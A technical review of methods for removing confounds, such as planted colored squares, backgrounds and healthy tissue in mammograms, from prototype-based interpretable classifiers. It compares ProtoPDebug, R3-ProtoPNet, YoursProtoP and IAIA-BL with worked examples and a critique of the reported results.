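Donnelly and colleagues state that their performance guarantees hold "with respect to the training set". This is a serious limitation for a confounded model because the blue square lowers the training loss, so removing it raises that loss no matter how many errors the square causes on other data. Proto-RSet cannot distinguish this increase from the one caused by removing a good wing prototype.

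Suppose that w₁ in the worked example is the weight on the blue square. At a weight of 1, the user can remove the square. But the loss added by removing a prototype grows with the square of its weight. If w₁* were 2 and H stayed the same, the removal would add 0.30 instead of 0.075. The loss would reach 1.10, above the limit of 0.88, and the program would report that the prototype cannot be removed. So the more weight training has put on a confound, the more likely the program is to report that it cannot be removed.

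For the user study with colored squares, the researchers raised the limit from 1.1 to 1.2 times the minimum loss, explaining that training loss was a less accurate guide to performance when the training set was confounded. In the example, this would raise the limit to 0.96, which is still too low to remove a square with a weight of 2. A hospital would also have trouble deciding how far to raise the limit, because a higher one allows more confounds to be removed but also allows final layers that are genuinely worse.

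Even a successful removal can leave the confound in use, because the freed weight may move to another prototype that matches the same confound. If both prototypes in the worked example match the square equally well, removing one raises the other's weight to 1.5. Their combined weight was 2, so three-quarters of the square's influence remains. If the user then tries to remove the second prototype, the program reports that this would break the limit.

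If the two confounded prototypes were exact duplicates, removing one would not change the class scores for any image. All four entries of H would be 0.2, the remaining weight would rise to 2, and the training loss would stay the same.

Shifts of this size occur in real models. When Donnelly and colleagues removed an arbitrary prototype of the least auklet, the weight of another prototype of the species rose from 5.0 to 9.0. They removed it to illustrate the method, not because it was confounded, but refitting works the same way in both cases. The user-study participant who overlooked seven confounded prototypes therefore left seven that could take on the weight of the removed ones. On average, participants' removals lowered accuracy on validation images by half a percentage point. Those images had no squares, so one would expect accuracy to rise if the model had stopped relying on the squares.

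Checking the prototypes whose weights increased most after a removal is a sensible precaution. This would reveal a second prototype that displays a square, but it could miss one that displays a wing and also responds to a square beside it.

Editing the final layer also can't improve the prototypes that remain. In the invented example, a higher weight on the mediocre wing prototype was enough to classify the three images correctly, but it also amplifies every poor match between that prototype and another bird's wing. A better wing prototype has to come from new candidates or retraining.

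## Retraining the network to avoid forbidden patches

ProtoPDebug retrains the prototypes themselves, with a penalty for matching any patch on the forbidden list. The penalty can move a prototype off the blue square and onto another part of the image, which editing the final layer cannot do. The list also applies in later rounds. Bontempelli and colleagues designed the method this way because if a prototype is deleted and the others are retrained, one of them can learn the same confound.

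### The debugging loop

In each round, a person inspects the prototypes and adds any confounds to the forbidden list. They can also add good parts to the valid list. The program then retrains the network with both lists. The rounds continue until the person finds no confounds.

In the code that Bontempelli and colleagues released, the person presses one of three keys to forbid, skip or remember each highlighted patch, then crops the chosen patches by hand. Cropping by hand takes extra time, but it avoids the automatic boxes around 95% of the activation, which could cover most of a photograph. Each round starts from the previous round's network, and a training run takes 5 to 30 minutes on a machine with two graphics cards.

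Ideally, retraining would change only what the person objected to. Bontempelli and colleagues first state the goal as keeping the network as close as possible to the current one while requiring its prototypes to activate little or not at all on forbidden patches. This strict requirement is hard to optimize, so they replace it with a penalty. Their final training objective also omits the term for closeness to the current network, so good prototypes can drift during retraining.

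### The forgetting and remembering losses

The penalty is called the forgetting loss. For each class, it takes the highest activation of any of the class's prototypes on any patch forbidden for that class, and it averages these values over all classes:

forgetting loss = (1/v) Σ_y max act(p, f)

Here v is the number of classes, p runs over the prototypes of class y, and f runs over the patches forbidden for class y. In the invented example with two classes, the auklet's square prototype has an activation of 6.8 on the forbidden square and its wing prototype has 0.7. The auklet contributes the maximum, 6.8. The albatross contributes 0 because it has no forbidden patches, so the loss is 6.8/2 = 3.4.

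Because the maximum covers every prototype of the class, the penalty also applies to prototypes that nobody marked. If two auklet prototypes match the square, training pushes the closer one away until the other is closer, then pushes that one away too. This is an advantage over removing a prototype from the final layer, where an overlooked duplicate can take over the removed prototype's weight. The penalty is less reliable for a prototype that responds to a wing and a square together, because it may activate only weakly on a cut-out of the square alone.

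The remembering loss does the reverse for valid patches. It takes the lowest activation of any of the class's prototypes on any of its valid patches, averages over classes and reverses the sign:

remembering loss = −(1/v) Σ_y min act(p, g)

where g runs over the valid patches of class y. Training minimizes the total loss, so the minus sign makes it raise this lowest activation.

The two losses resemble the separation and cluster losses of an ordinary ProtoPNet, but they apply to patches that a person has chosen and use activations instead of squared distances. The full objective is

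total loss = cross-entropy + 0.5 × cluster loss + 0.08 × separation loss + λ_f × forgetting loss + λ_r × remembering loss

In the bird experiments, λ_f was 100 and λ_r was 0.

### What a weight of 100 does

The table shows the penalty for a prototype at various squared distances from a forbidden patch, with ε set to 0.0001. The slope is how much the activation falls per unit of squared distance.

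| Squared distance | Activation | Slope | Activation × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 | 9,999 | 921 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 98 | 461 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 | 9.1 | 240 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 69 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.009 | 9.5 |

The penalty falls steeply near the forbidden patch and then flattens out. At a squared distance of 0.1, moving away lowers it 18 times as fast as at a squared distance of 1. If a prototype coincides exactly with the forbidden patch, gradient descent has no direction in which to push it, because the squared distance is at its minimum there. This should rarely happen, because a patch usually has slightly different features when it is cut out than when it is inside a photograph.

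For the forgetting loss, Bontempelli and colleagues set ε to 0.00000001. This doubles the activation for an exact match to 18.42 but barely changes it at squared distances of 0.1 and above.

The last column can be compared with the cross-entropy if all classes have equally many images, because both losses then give each class a share of 1/v and the number of classes cancels out. A network that guesses evenly among 20 species has a cross-entropy of 3.0. Moving a prototype from a squared distance of 0.1 to 1 reduces the weighted penalty by 171, which is likely far more than the prototype contributes to classification. The penalty therefore dominates training when a prototype is close to a forbidden patch.

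Farther away, the ordinary losses can balance the penalty. Suppose that every training image of a species contains the same square and that only the cluster loss pulls the prototype toward it. If s is the squared distance between the prototype and the square, the cluster loss contributes 0.5s and the penalty contributes λ_f times the activation. Their sum is lowest when s(s + 1) = 2λ_f.

| Forgetting weight λ_f | Squared distance where the prototype settles | Activation on the square |
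|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 13.7 | 0.07 |

A higher weight pushes the prototype farther from the square, but the activation never reaches zero. In a real image, the prototype may become closer to another part than to the square before it moves that far. The cluster loss uses only the closest match, so it pulls the prototype toward the new part. Since the network also keeps only the highest of the 49 activations, the square no longer affects this prototype's score in images where the new part matches better.

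The new part could be a wing or another confound, and the forgetting loss treats both the same unless someone has forbidden one. A very high weight also does more harm if a cut-out includes part of the bird. Bontempelli and colleagues report results for only one forgetting weight in the bird experiments, so they do not show how much this choice affects the outcome.

### What the remembering loss protects

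Bontempelli and colleagues introduced the remembering loss to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses useful knowledge as it learns something new. Each round of retraining pushes prototypes away from more forbidden patches, which may also move a prototype away from a good part it had already learned. The remembering loss counters this by rewarding prototypes that stay close to patches on the valid list.

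In the chest X-ray experiment, leaving the loss out of the last two rounds lowered the final F1 score from 0.54 to 0.40. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of a class's images that the network recognizes and the share of its predictions for that class that are correct, so it is low if either share is low.

The formula has a drawback when a class has several good parts. Suppose the auklet has a wing prototype and a beak prototype, and the valid list contains a wing patch and a beak patch. The lowest activation will come from a mismatched pair, such as the wing prototype on the beak patch. Training raises this activation by pulling the wing prototype toward the beak, even though it already matched the wing. A small weight λ_r limits this effect, and the X-ray experiment used only 0.01.

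### Five bird species with natural backgrounds

The main test of the full loop was the bird study with natural backgrounds. Bontempelli and colleagues found the 20 species most affected by background, trained new networks on only those 20, and ranked the species again to choose the five to correct. They needed the second ranking because the separation loss can lead to different prototypes when there are fewer classes to separate.

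For the test photographs, the released code moves each species' background to the next species in the list. This makes the original background a poor guide to the label. The swap is imperfect, though, because the first three species are all albatrosses and can still have open sea behind them afterward.

Besides F1, the researchers measured activation precision, the share of a prototype's activation that falls inside the bird's outline. They computed this share from the 5% of pixels with the highest activation in each image and averaged it over the images. The table compares an ordinary ProtoPNet with the network after the final round of feedback. The two precision values in each cell are for the species' two prototypes.

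| Species | F1 before | F1 after | Activation precision before | Activation precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.84, 0.84 |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.73, 0.48 | 0.94, 0.95 |
| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.27, 0.93 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.89, 0.89 |
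| Average reported | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

Bontempelli and colleagues report that average activation precision rose from 0.68 to 0.90, but the 0.68 covers only the first prototype of each species. The average over all ten prototypes was 0.72 before the feedback, so the gain was about 18 percentage points instead of 22, which is still a large shift toward the birds.

The F1 gains were much less even. The flycatcher and the violetear each gained 0.26, together about four-fifths of the total improvement. The seaside sparrow gained only 0.01 even though its activation precision rose from 0.79 to 0.95, perhaps because its prototypes moved onto parts of the bird that other sparrows share.

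One of the violetear's prototypes was already good, and its activation precision fell slightly, from 0.93 to 0.89. With the remembering loss switched off, nothing specifically protected it. The final values for each species' two prototypes are nearly identical, possibly because both prototypes settled on the same part of the bird. ProtoPNet has no reward for distinct prototypes that would discourage this. If they did settle on the same part, the network distinguishes each of these species by little more than that part.

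### New confounds after the first correction

In the first round, two of the five species had prototypes for branches, and another had one for sky. After the participants forbade these patches and the network trained again, most of these confounds did not return. But the black-footed albatross now had a prototype for the sea. The participants forbade that too, and after the second retraining they accepted all ten prototypes.

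The sea was probably already in the training photographs, but none of the first network's prototypes showed it. People can only give feedback on confounds that the current prototypes display. Once the penalty rules out the easiest feature, the ordinary losses favor the next easiest, which the frozen backbone still encodes.

For example, suppose that every image of a species contains branches, sea and a wing, and that the smallest squared distance a single prototype can reach is 0.01 for the branches, 0.05 for the sea and 0.10 for the wing. If only the cluster loss matters, training first moves the prototype to the branches. If a person forbids the branches, retraining moves it to the sea, and if they then forbid the sea, it moves to the wing. The person has to inspect the prototype three times, because the sea appears only after the first correction and the wing only after the second.

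With more prototypes per class, one round can reveal several confounds, or the same one several times, as happened with the colored squares. The number of rounds needed therefore depends on how many confounds are easier to learn than the real parts and how many of them the prototypes show at once. Nobody knows these numbers in advance for natural photographs.

New confounds can appear even if the person has forbidden all the known ones from the start. In the experiment with colored squares, Bontempelli and colleagues gave ProtoPDebug a cut-out of each of the three squares before training. The network avoided the squares and did as well on the test images as one trained on images without squares, but it occasionally learned a prototype for water, which they had not forbidden.

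Retraining the network, for example on additional images, could introduce a confound even after a person has accepted every prototype. Keeping the list of forbidden patches for future training would prevent some confounds from returning, but a person would still need to inspect each retrained network.

### Why a penalty does not guarantee compliance

A network can keep matching a forbidden confound if this reduces the other losses by more than it raises the penalty. With a penalty weight of 100, this is unlikely for a near-exact match, but the penalty becomes weak at larger distances. The last training step can then amplify the remaining activation, because the forgetting loss limits a prototype's activation on the forbidden patch but does not depend on the prototype's weight in the final layer. If a square raises an activation by only 0.1, a final-layer weight of 10 still adds a full point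 to the class score.

The stored patch may also be a poor example of the confound. The program runs the patch through the backbone without its surroundings, whereas each cell in a photograph's grid also depends on the surrounding pixels. A prototype could therefore be far from the stored patch of a branch but close to the same branch in the photograph. The problem is greater for confounds that vary, such as the sky.

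If a person forbids the sea only for the black-footed albatross, it can still affect that species' predictions through the prototypes of other seabirds.

Bontempelli and colleagues froze the pretrained layers of the backbone, which makes another kind of failure less likely. If these layers could change, training might lower the penalty by changing the features of the isolated cut-out while prototypes still matched the confound in whole photographs.

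Retraining can leave some prototypes focused on forbidden patches. Donnelly and colleagues used ProtoPDebug, with the same forgetting weight of 100, to retrain their model of 200 bird species. After one round, 21 prototypes still focused mostly on colored squares. Further rounds might have removed some of them, since the method relies on repeated inspection.

### How far the bird results reach

The test was small. People inspected only ten prototypes, two for each of five species, while the network had 20 species and presumably 40 prototypes. The other 30 may still have been matching backgrounds. Bontempelli and colleagues report no scores for the other 15 species, and retraining could have shifted errors to them from the five corrected species.

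The 20 species had 569 test photographs, or about 28 each. Recognizing one more photograph therefore raises the share of a species' photographs that the network recognizes by about 0.035, so the gains of 0.05 and 0.06 for the swallow and the albatross could come from one or two photographs each. The selection of species may also have exaggerated the gains, because some species probably ranked among the worst five partly through bad luck in training and would tend to improve in a new training run even without feedback.

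The results after debugging differed in the first version of the study, which the researchers posted in 2022. The ordinary ProtoPNet had the same scores in both versions for all five species, but F1 after debugging averaged 0.62 in the first version and 0.69 in the later one. In the first version, the flycatcher reached only 0.40 instead of 0.64, the sparrow did better at 0.60, and the swallow fell from 0.77 to 0.75. The network also learned a different new confound, a chain, after it stopped matching branches. Activation precision was much more stable, at 0.88 and 0.90. The movement of prototypes onto the birds therefore appears more repeatable than the gain in F1.

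Two further comparisons would make the results easier to interpret. The corrected network received extra training, so comparing it with an ordinary ProtoPNet trained for just as long would show how much of the gain came from the feedback. Comparing its F1 with that of the network trained on birds alone would show how much improvement was possible. The researchers trained such a network to choose the five species, but they do not report its scores on them.

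Later studies have used ProtoPDebug mainly for comparison. Donnelly and colleagues tested it, and *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* compares it with other retraining methods. The latter study uses four image datasets with known confounds, including photographs of birds on land and water backgrounds and images of skin lesions. Neither study repeats the natural-background experiment with its several rounds of feedback from new participants.

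## Rating, replacing and splitting flawed prototypes

The forgetting loss pushes a prototype off a confound but does not control where it goes, so the prototype can move from the branches to the sea. Other methods specify what should replace the prototype. The earliest of these worked on text and other sequences, and people chose the replacements.

### Swapping prototypes in text classifiers

*Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced ProSeNet, a network that compares a whole sequence, such as a restaurant review or a car's fault log, with prototype sequences. Users can create, revise or delete prototypes. The network then trains further with each prototype tied to the sequence the user approved. Projection is switched off during this training because it could replace that sequence.

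To test this, Ming and colleagues showed people a restaurant review with three prototypes and asked which one expressed the most similar sentiment. The network's closest match agreed with the most popular answer on 61.8% of questions. The researchers then examined the prototypes behind the disagreements, deleted 5 and replaced 13 with more typical reviews. Agreement rose to 68.2%, and test accuracy barely changed. Each round had only 70 questions, and "none of the above" was the most popular answer to 13% of them, so the improvement amounts to about four questions.

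Tying prototypes to approved sequences makes relapse, the return of a removed confound, less likely but not impossible. Further training changes the encoder, the part of the network that turns sequences into vectors, so an approved review may come to match others because they share a confounding phrase.

*Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues, 2021) offers users more choices with iProto-TREX. After a user removes, adds or replaces a prototype, only the final layer is retrained. Users who dislike a prototype but have no replacement in mind can let the network relearn it while the others stay frozen. Users can also suggest a replacement and rate their certainty from 0 to 1. Training then moves the old prototype toward the suggestion, and moves it closer when the user is more certain.

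In one example, the suggested prototype was "They offer a bad service." At a certainty of 0.5, the suggestion had no effect because any two clearly negative reviews already have a similarity above 0.5. At 1.0, the sentence became a prototype. Accuracy stayed between 93.6% and 93.8% throughout.

Stable accuracy after a replacement is reassuring if the old prototype's only flaw was wordiness, but it can also mean that other prototypes carry the same information. When Friedrich and colleagues removed the most influential prototype for each test film review, one network's accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Guessing would give 50%, so the remaining prototypes still supplied much of the evidence. In a network built on a different language model, accuracy fell from 85% to 50%.

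Bontempelli and colleagues consider iProto-TREX prone to relearning confounds because it has no forgetting loss. If a user rejects a prototype because of a confounding phrase and lets the network relearn the prototype, training uses the same reviews and losses as before, so the network can easily learn the same phrase again.

### Turning 700 ratings into a reward model

R3-ProtoPNet, which Li and colleagues developed for images, replaces the user's individual choices with a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate a prototype's activation map. The method then applies the three steps it is named for: reweighing, reselection and retraining.

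The reward model learns from the raters' scores, which range from 1 to 5. The table shows the rubric's base rating for each degree of overlap with the bird.

| Share of the highlighted area on the bird | Base rating |
|---|---|
| More than 80% | 5 |
| 50% to 80% | 4 |
| 20% to 50% | 3 |
| Some, but less than 20% | 2 |
| None | 1 |

Raters could add or deduct a point based on which body part a prototype highlighted, so a prototype that highlighted a distinctive crest could earn a 5 even if 40% of the highlighted area was sky.

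Li and colleagues used 500 of their 700 rated combinations of prototype and photograph for training. They paired the ratings with one another and discarded pairs in which the two ratings differed by less than half a point. This produced about 49,000 comparisons without more work from the raters.

The reward model receives the photograph and the activation map and outputs a reward r between 0 and 1. Training uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula that turns two scores into the probability that people prefer one item to the other:

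P(a preferred to b) = exp(r_a) / (exp(r_a) + exp(r_b))

If map a has a reward of 0.78 and map b has 0.13, the formula gives a 66% probability that people prefer a. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' preferences as probable as possible. Because the rewards differ by at most 1, the probability cannot exceed 73%, but the later steps use only the rewards.

The reward model picked the preferred map in 90.1% of 14,000 comparisons from the other 200 ratings. This is a good result, but 200 ratings can form 19,900 pairs, so the test apparently also left out pairs with close ratings.

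A reward model's main advantage is that it saves human time. Six people rated each of the 700 combinations, giving 4,200 judgments. At six seconds per image, the speed of participants in the ProtoPDebug study, this would take seven hours. At that speed, one person would need about 17 hours to inspect all 2,000 prototypes of a bird network, with five images each, and another 17 after every retraining. The reward model can score all the prototypes automatically, including those created after people gave their ratings.

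### Why reweighing cannot rescue a background prototype

Reweighing moves a prototype toward patches where its activation map earns a high reward. For each prototype, it maximizes

Σ_i r_i / (100 d_i² + 1)

The sum runs over the training images of the prototype's class. For image i, d_i is the distance from the prototype to the closest patch, and r_i is the reward for the prototype's activation map on that image. Only the prototype changes in this step, so the sum can grow only if the prototype moves closer to some of these patches, and patches from images with higher rewards count more.

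Suppose a prototype matches a wing in one photograph, with a reward of 0.8, and the sky in another, with a reward of 0.1. The two patches are a distance of 1 apart, and the prototype lies on the line between them. The table shows how strongly the objective pulls the prototype toward each patch.

| Distance to wing | Distance to sky | Pull toward wing | Pull toward sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.118 | 0.015 |
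| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.060 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.021 | 0.500 |

The prototype moves to the wing if it starts at the midpoint. If it starts near the sky, it moves closer to the sky, although the wing's reward is eight times as high.

A prototype that sits fully on background cannot reach the wing, because its closest patch in every photograph is background and the sum therefore contains no wing patches. Li and colleagues observed the same pattern in practice. Prototypes with a quality of 1 stayed where they were, while those with a quality of 2 or above were more likely to improve.

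Reselection handles prototypes that reweighing cannot move. If a prototype's average reward is below a threshold, the program picks a random patch from a random training image of the same class. It replaces the prototype with this patch if the new average reward is above a second, higher threshold and no other prototype already uses the patch. Otherwise it draws again. Li and colleagues used random draws instead of searching for the patch with the highest reward because they took less computation and gave more varied prototypes.

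They set the thresholds separately for each network after looking at its rewards. For the bird networks, the threshold for replacing a prototype ranged from 0.18 to 0.35, and the threshold for accepting a new patch ranged from 0.40 to 0.50. Reselection replaced 11% to 19% of the prototypes, and reweighing adjusted 30% to 43%.

### Accuracy before and after retraining

Li and colleagues tested the method on six ProtoPNets for 200 bird species, and the table gives averages over the six. The written procedure lists reweighing before reselection, but the table follows the results, which put reselection first.

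| Stage | Test accuracy | Average reward | Activation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ProtoPNet | 78.4% | 0.47 | 73.2% |
| After reselection | Not reported | 0.53 | 81.8% |
| After reweighing | 57.5% | 0.58 | 86.1% |
| After retraining | 79.6% | 0.60 | 86.8% |

Accuracy fell by 21 points before retraining because the first two steps change only the prototypes, so the backbone and final layer still fit the old ones. For example, a weight that suited a sea prototype may now multiply the activation of a wing prototype that matches several seabirds. Some of the loss may also come from losing background information that helped classify the test photographs.

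Reselection probably caused most of the drop. Li and colleagues also applied their method to two newer kinds of prototype network and measured accuracy after every step. In one, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 73.4% after reselection and to 71.8% after reweighing, then rose to 85.3% after retraining. Accuracy followed the same pattern in the other.

After retraining, accuracy rose by 0.8 to 2.0 points in five of the six bird networks and fell by 0.3 points in the sixth. As in the ProtoPDebug study, some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the feedback.

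Retraining can't make up for poor feedback. When Li and colleagues combined the predictions of all six networks, accuracy was 82.9% before the repair and 84.4% after it. When they trained the reward model on only 100 ratings, accuracy after the repair was 77.7%. The repair didn't improve accuracy until the reward model had 300 ratings.

The retraining step uses the ordinary ProtoPNet losses, which don't penalize prototypes for returning to the background. But average activation precision and reward both rose slightly during retraining, which suggests that such returns were not widespread. One likely reason is that the cluster loss, like reweighing, acts on a prototype's closest patch. It therefore keeps a prototype that starts on a wing near the wing, just as reweighing keeps a background prototype on the background. Prototypes for individual species could still have returned to the background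 without changing the averages much, since each network has 1,000 or 2,000 prototypes.

### What a higher reward says about confounds

Li and colleagues conclude that their method makes the model depend less on spurious features, and argue that removing these features improves accuracy and interpretability together. Their results clearly show that the prototypes moved onto the birds, but there is much weaker evidence that the networks stopped using the background.

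The reward rises partly because the first two steps select and move prototypes to increase it. Activation precision is a more independent measure, since it uses the birds' outlines instead of the reward model. But it also depends on where the highlighted area falls, which is mostly what the raters scored. If a wing prototype's activation partly depends on the sea around the wing, both measures can be high while the sea still affects the prediction.

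Under the rubric, any confound that lies on the object also gets a high rating. Suppose a colored square covers part of a bird's wing in every training image. A prototype that highlights the square is "on the bird" and starts with a 5. A careful rater could deduct one point, but the rating would still be good. Reselection could replace a sky prototype with this one. In medical images, a pen mark across a skin lesion would cause the same problem, so the rubric would need a separate question about artifacts.

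The accuracy gain doesn't show that the repaired networks rely less on the background either, because the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs. A species that usually appears over water does so in both. Bontempelli and colleagues planted confounds and swapped backgrounds in their bird experiments, but Li and colleagues did neither. Testing the repaired networks on photographs with swapped backgrounds would show how much they still rely on the background.

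Li and colleagues repeated the procedure on photographs of 196 car models, for which they had to train a new reward model. Average reward rose from 0.72 to 0.86, and accuracy rose by 0.6 to 2.0 points. They could not measure activation precision because they had no outlines of the cars, so the only evidence that the prototypes improved is the reward model's own scores.

Several high-reward prototypes of a class can also end up on the same part of the bird. Reselection rejects exact duplicates, but the ratings do not reward variety. If a species has five prototypes on the head, the model has little other evidence for identifying it when the head is hidden.

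### Splitting a prototype that mixes two things

The ratings miss prototypes that match a bird's head in some photographs and its wing in others. *Personalized Interpretability* addresses this with YoursProtoP, a method that splits such a prototype in two.

YoursProtoP builds on PIP-Net, a prototype network in which classes can share prototypes. Each PIP-Net prototype has its own kernel, a small set of weights used to compute its activation in every grid cell. A softmax then makes the activations of all prototypes in a cell add up to 1, so when one prototype's activation rises, the total for the others falls.

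The split starts by duplicating the prototype's kernel and its final-layer weights. At first, the two copies are identical and share the original's cells. If the original had an activation of 0.90 in a cell, each copy has 0.47. The class scores change little because both copies keep the original's weights.

Next, the user sorts the patches that most strongly activate the prototype into concept A, concept B or "something else". The program adds a reference set of patches that belong to other prototypes.

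Training then changes only the two kernels. For a patch in group A, the loss is −log(p), where p is the first copy's activation, and for a patch in group B it uses the second copy's activation. Because of the softmax, raising one copy's activation tends to lower the other's. For a reference patch, each copy adds

2 × max(0, −log(1 − p) − 0.1)

This term is zero when the copy's activation is below about 0.095. The term prevents the copies from taking over patches that belong to other prototypes. Finally, the program gives the two copies new weights in the final layer and trains those weights for one pass through the data.

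The program finds candidates for splitting, so users don't have to search through hundreds of prototypes. It looks for prototypes whose patches form at least two groups, with similar features within each group, and ranks these prototypes by how different their groups are. It can also use the groups to split the prototypes automatically.

In a test on bird photographs, the program automatically split the ten prototypes it ranked as most mixed. Their purity, the share of a prototype's patches that show its most common body part, rose from 0.84 to 0.90, while the network's accuracy stayed at 84.3%. On computer-generated birds, however, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew, so splitting every doubtful prototype could make the network less accurate.

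The user study had 54 participants, 18 for each of three image collections. Each participant judged the ten prototypes that the program ranked as most mixed, sorted the patches of any they found inconsistent, and then assessed the results.

| Result | Birds | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes judged inconsistent | 91.7% | 86.1% | 70.6% |
| Split prototypes judged more consistent | 88.3% | 84.2% | 80.4% |
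| Agreement between participants on the sorting | 89% | 87% | 50% |
| Average time, in minutes and seconds | 6:09 | 9:45 | 7:58 |

The sorting was quick, and participants largely agreed on birds and cars. They agreed much less on pets, possibly because those prototypes mixed more than two concepts. The high approval of the new prototypes is less convincing because the form identified which group of images came from the participant's own sorting, which may have encouraged people to prefer it. The accuracy and purity results come from the automatic splits, so they don't measure how the participants' splits affected the network.

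### Dropping the half that shows the confound

Splitting could help remove a confound when a prototype matches the object in some images and the confound in others. If a prototype matches both wings and sky, for example, forbidding it would remove a useful wing detector, and accepting it would leave the confound in place. With YoursProtoP, a user could put the wing patches in group A and the sky patches in group B, then set the sky copy's final-layer weights to zero.

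*Personalized Interpretability* does not test this use. It mentions removing confounds only as the aim of earlier work, and it measures consistency and accuracy. *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (2023) provides some support for the second step, because people corrected a network by disabling undesired prototypes. But evidence that each step works separately does not show that splitting a prototype cleanly separates a confound from an object.

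Splitting alone wouldn't reduce the dependence on a confound. A prototype that matches only the sky is consistent, and users would probably approve of it if they were rating only consistency. The split could even increase the sky's influence. The sky copy would have its own final-layer weights instead of sharing one set with the wing, and training could raise those weights if the sky predicts the label. The user would therefore have to disable the sky copy and keep its weights at zero during any later training.

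Disabling the sky copy would also have a different effect from deleting it. Suppose that, in a sky cell, the sky copy has an activation of 0.85, the wing copy 0.05 and all other prototypes together 0.10. If the program sets the sky copy's final-layer weights to zero but keeps its kernel, the wing copy's activation stays at 0.05. If it deletes the kernel, the softmax divides the cell among the remaining prototypes, and the wing copy's activation rises to 0.33. The sky would then contribute to the class score through the wing copy.

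Sorting can't help when the object and the confound appear together in every patch. If a colored square always sits next to the wing, all the patches look alike, and the user has nothing to put in the second group. Sorting would require images that show one without the other, and a confounded training set may contain few or none.

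## Marking image regions instead of prototypes: mammography

A person can outline the wing in the training images to separate it from the square next to it. Training then penalizes any prototype that activates outside the outline. The first prototype network trained this way classified mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast.

### Healthy tissue as evidence of a lesion

In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) first trained an ordinary ProtoPNet on mammograms from the Duke University Health System. The network's validation accuracy was high, but some of its prototypes for spiculated masses, which have thin spikes along their edges, showed healthy tissue.

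Models trained on mammograms are prone to this kind of error. The Duke collection had 1,136 images from 484 patients, and in a set that small, a background feature can easily correlate with the label by coincidence. The lesion fills only a small part of a mammogram, and the rest contains plenty of other information. For example, breast density is a clue to the patient's age, which helps predict cancer but doesn't describe the lesion.

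Cropping the image tightly around the lesion would remove most of this information, but it can also remove information the network needs. Barnett and colleagues tried it on CBIS-DDSM, a public collection of mammograms, where the task was to distinguish spiculated masses from others. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the network scores a random positive image above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC fell from 0.80 with 100 pixels of surrounding tissue on each side of the lesion to 0.64 without them, possibly because the tighter crop cut off part of the lesion's edge.

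The problem also occurs outside the Duke images. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* trained three kinds of prototype network on whole mammograms from CBIS-DDSM, without marking any regions for them. It counted a prototype as relevant if at least one of its ten best-matching training patches covered the center of an annotated abnormality.

| Network | Prototypes in use | Share that were relevant |
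|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 400 | 36% |
| BRAIxProtoPNet++ (a ProtoPNet that also learns from a second network) | 400 | 30% |
| PIP-Net | 90 on average | 28% |

This is a lenient standard, since the other nine patches could show anything, but most prototypes still failed it, although the share that failed varied widely between ProtoPNet's training runs. The failed prototypes showed normal tissue, the black area around the breast, edges or the chest muscle. Some of them may have been harmless, because a prototype that matches every image equally well can't favor one class. But the final layer gave weight to such prototypes. The problem was not apparent from accuracy, as the three networks had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.79, compared with 0.80 for the best ordinary networks.

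### Penalizing a network for using irrelevant pixels

The idea of marking pixels is older than its use in prototype networks. Ross and colleagues proposed it in 2017 for any classifier that learns by gradient descent, and called their penalty "right for the right reasons". As Bontempelli and colleagues describe it, a person supplies a mask for each image, and training adds a penalty for sensitivity to the irrelevant pixels. If m_i is the mask for image i, with 1 at every irrelevant pixel and 0 at every relevant one, the penalty is

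penalty = (1/n) Σ_i ‖m_i ⊙ G_i‖²

Here n is the number of images, and G_i is the gradient of the predicted probability with respect to the pixels, which shows how much the probability would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel, which sets the gradient to zero wherever the image is relevant. The double bars with the exponent add up the squares of the remaining values. If brightening a patch of healthy tissue would change the prediction, the penalty is positive, and training reduces it by making the prediction less sensitive to that patch.

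A prototype network already has a map of where each prototype matches, so Barnett and colleagues apply the mask to this activation map and don't use the gradient.

### The fine-annotation loss

Their network is called IAIA-BL, for "interpretable AI algorithm for breast lesions". A radiologist on the team marked 30 training images in detail, circling the most prominent features of the lesion's edge and tracing the rest of the edge with a line. The fine-annotation loss penalizes activation outside these marks:

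fine-annotation loss = Σ_i ( Σ_own ‖m_i ⊙ A_ij‖ + Σ_other ‖A_ij‖ )

A_ij is the activation map of prototype j on image i, and the double bars now stand for the square root of the sum of squares. The sum labeled "own" covers the prototypes of the image's class, which are allowed to activate on the marked region. The sum labeled "other" covers all remaining prototypes, which are not allowed to activate anywhere on the image.

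Suppose an image of a spiculated mass has only four pixels. A prototype for spiculated masses scores 3 on the pixel that shows the spikes, 4 on a pixel of healthy tissue and 0 on the other two. The mask removes the 3 from the loss, so the loss is 4. If the prototype moves to the spikes and stops matching the healthy tissue, the loss drops to 0. For a prototype of another type of mass with the same four scores, both the 3 and the 4 count, so the loss is √(9 + 16) = 5. That loss reaches 0 only if the prototype doesn't match any part of the image.

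This treatment of other classes is strict, because a lesion can have more than one kind of edge. In one of Barnett and colleagues' examples, a mass has a blurred edge on the right and a sharp edge on the left. The network correctly classifies the mass as blurred, but the left side activates the prototypes for sharp edges. That match is reasonable, yet the loss would penalize it in a training image.

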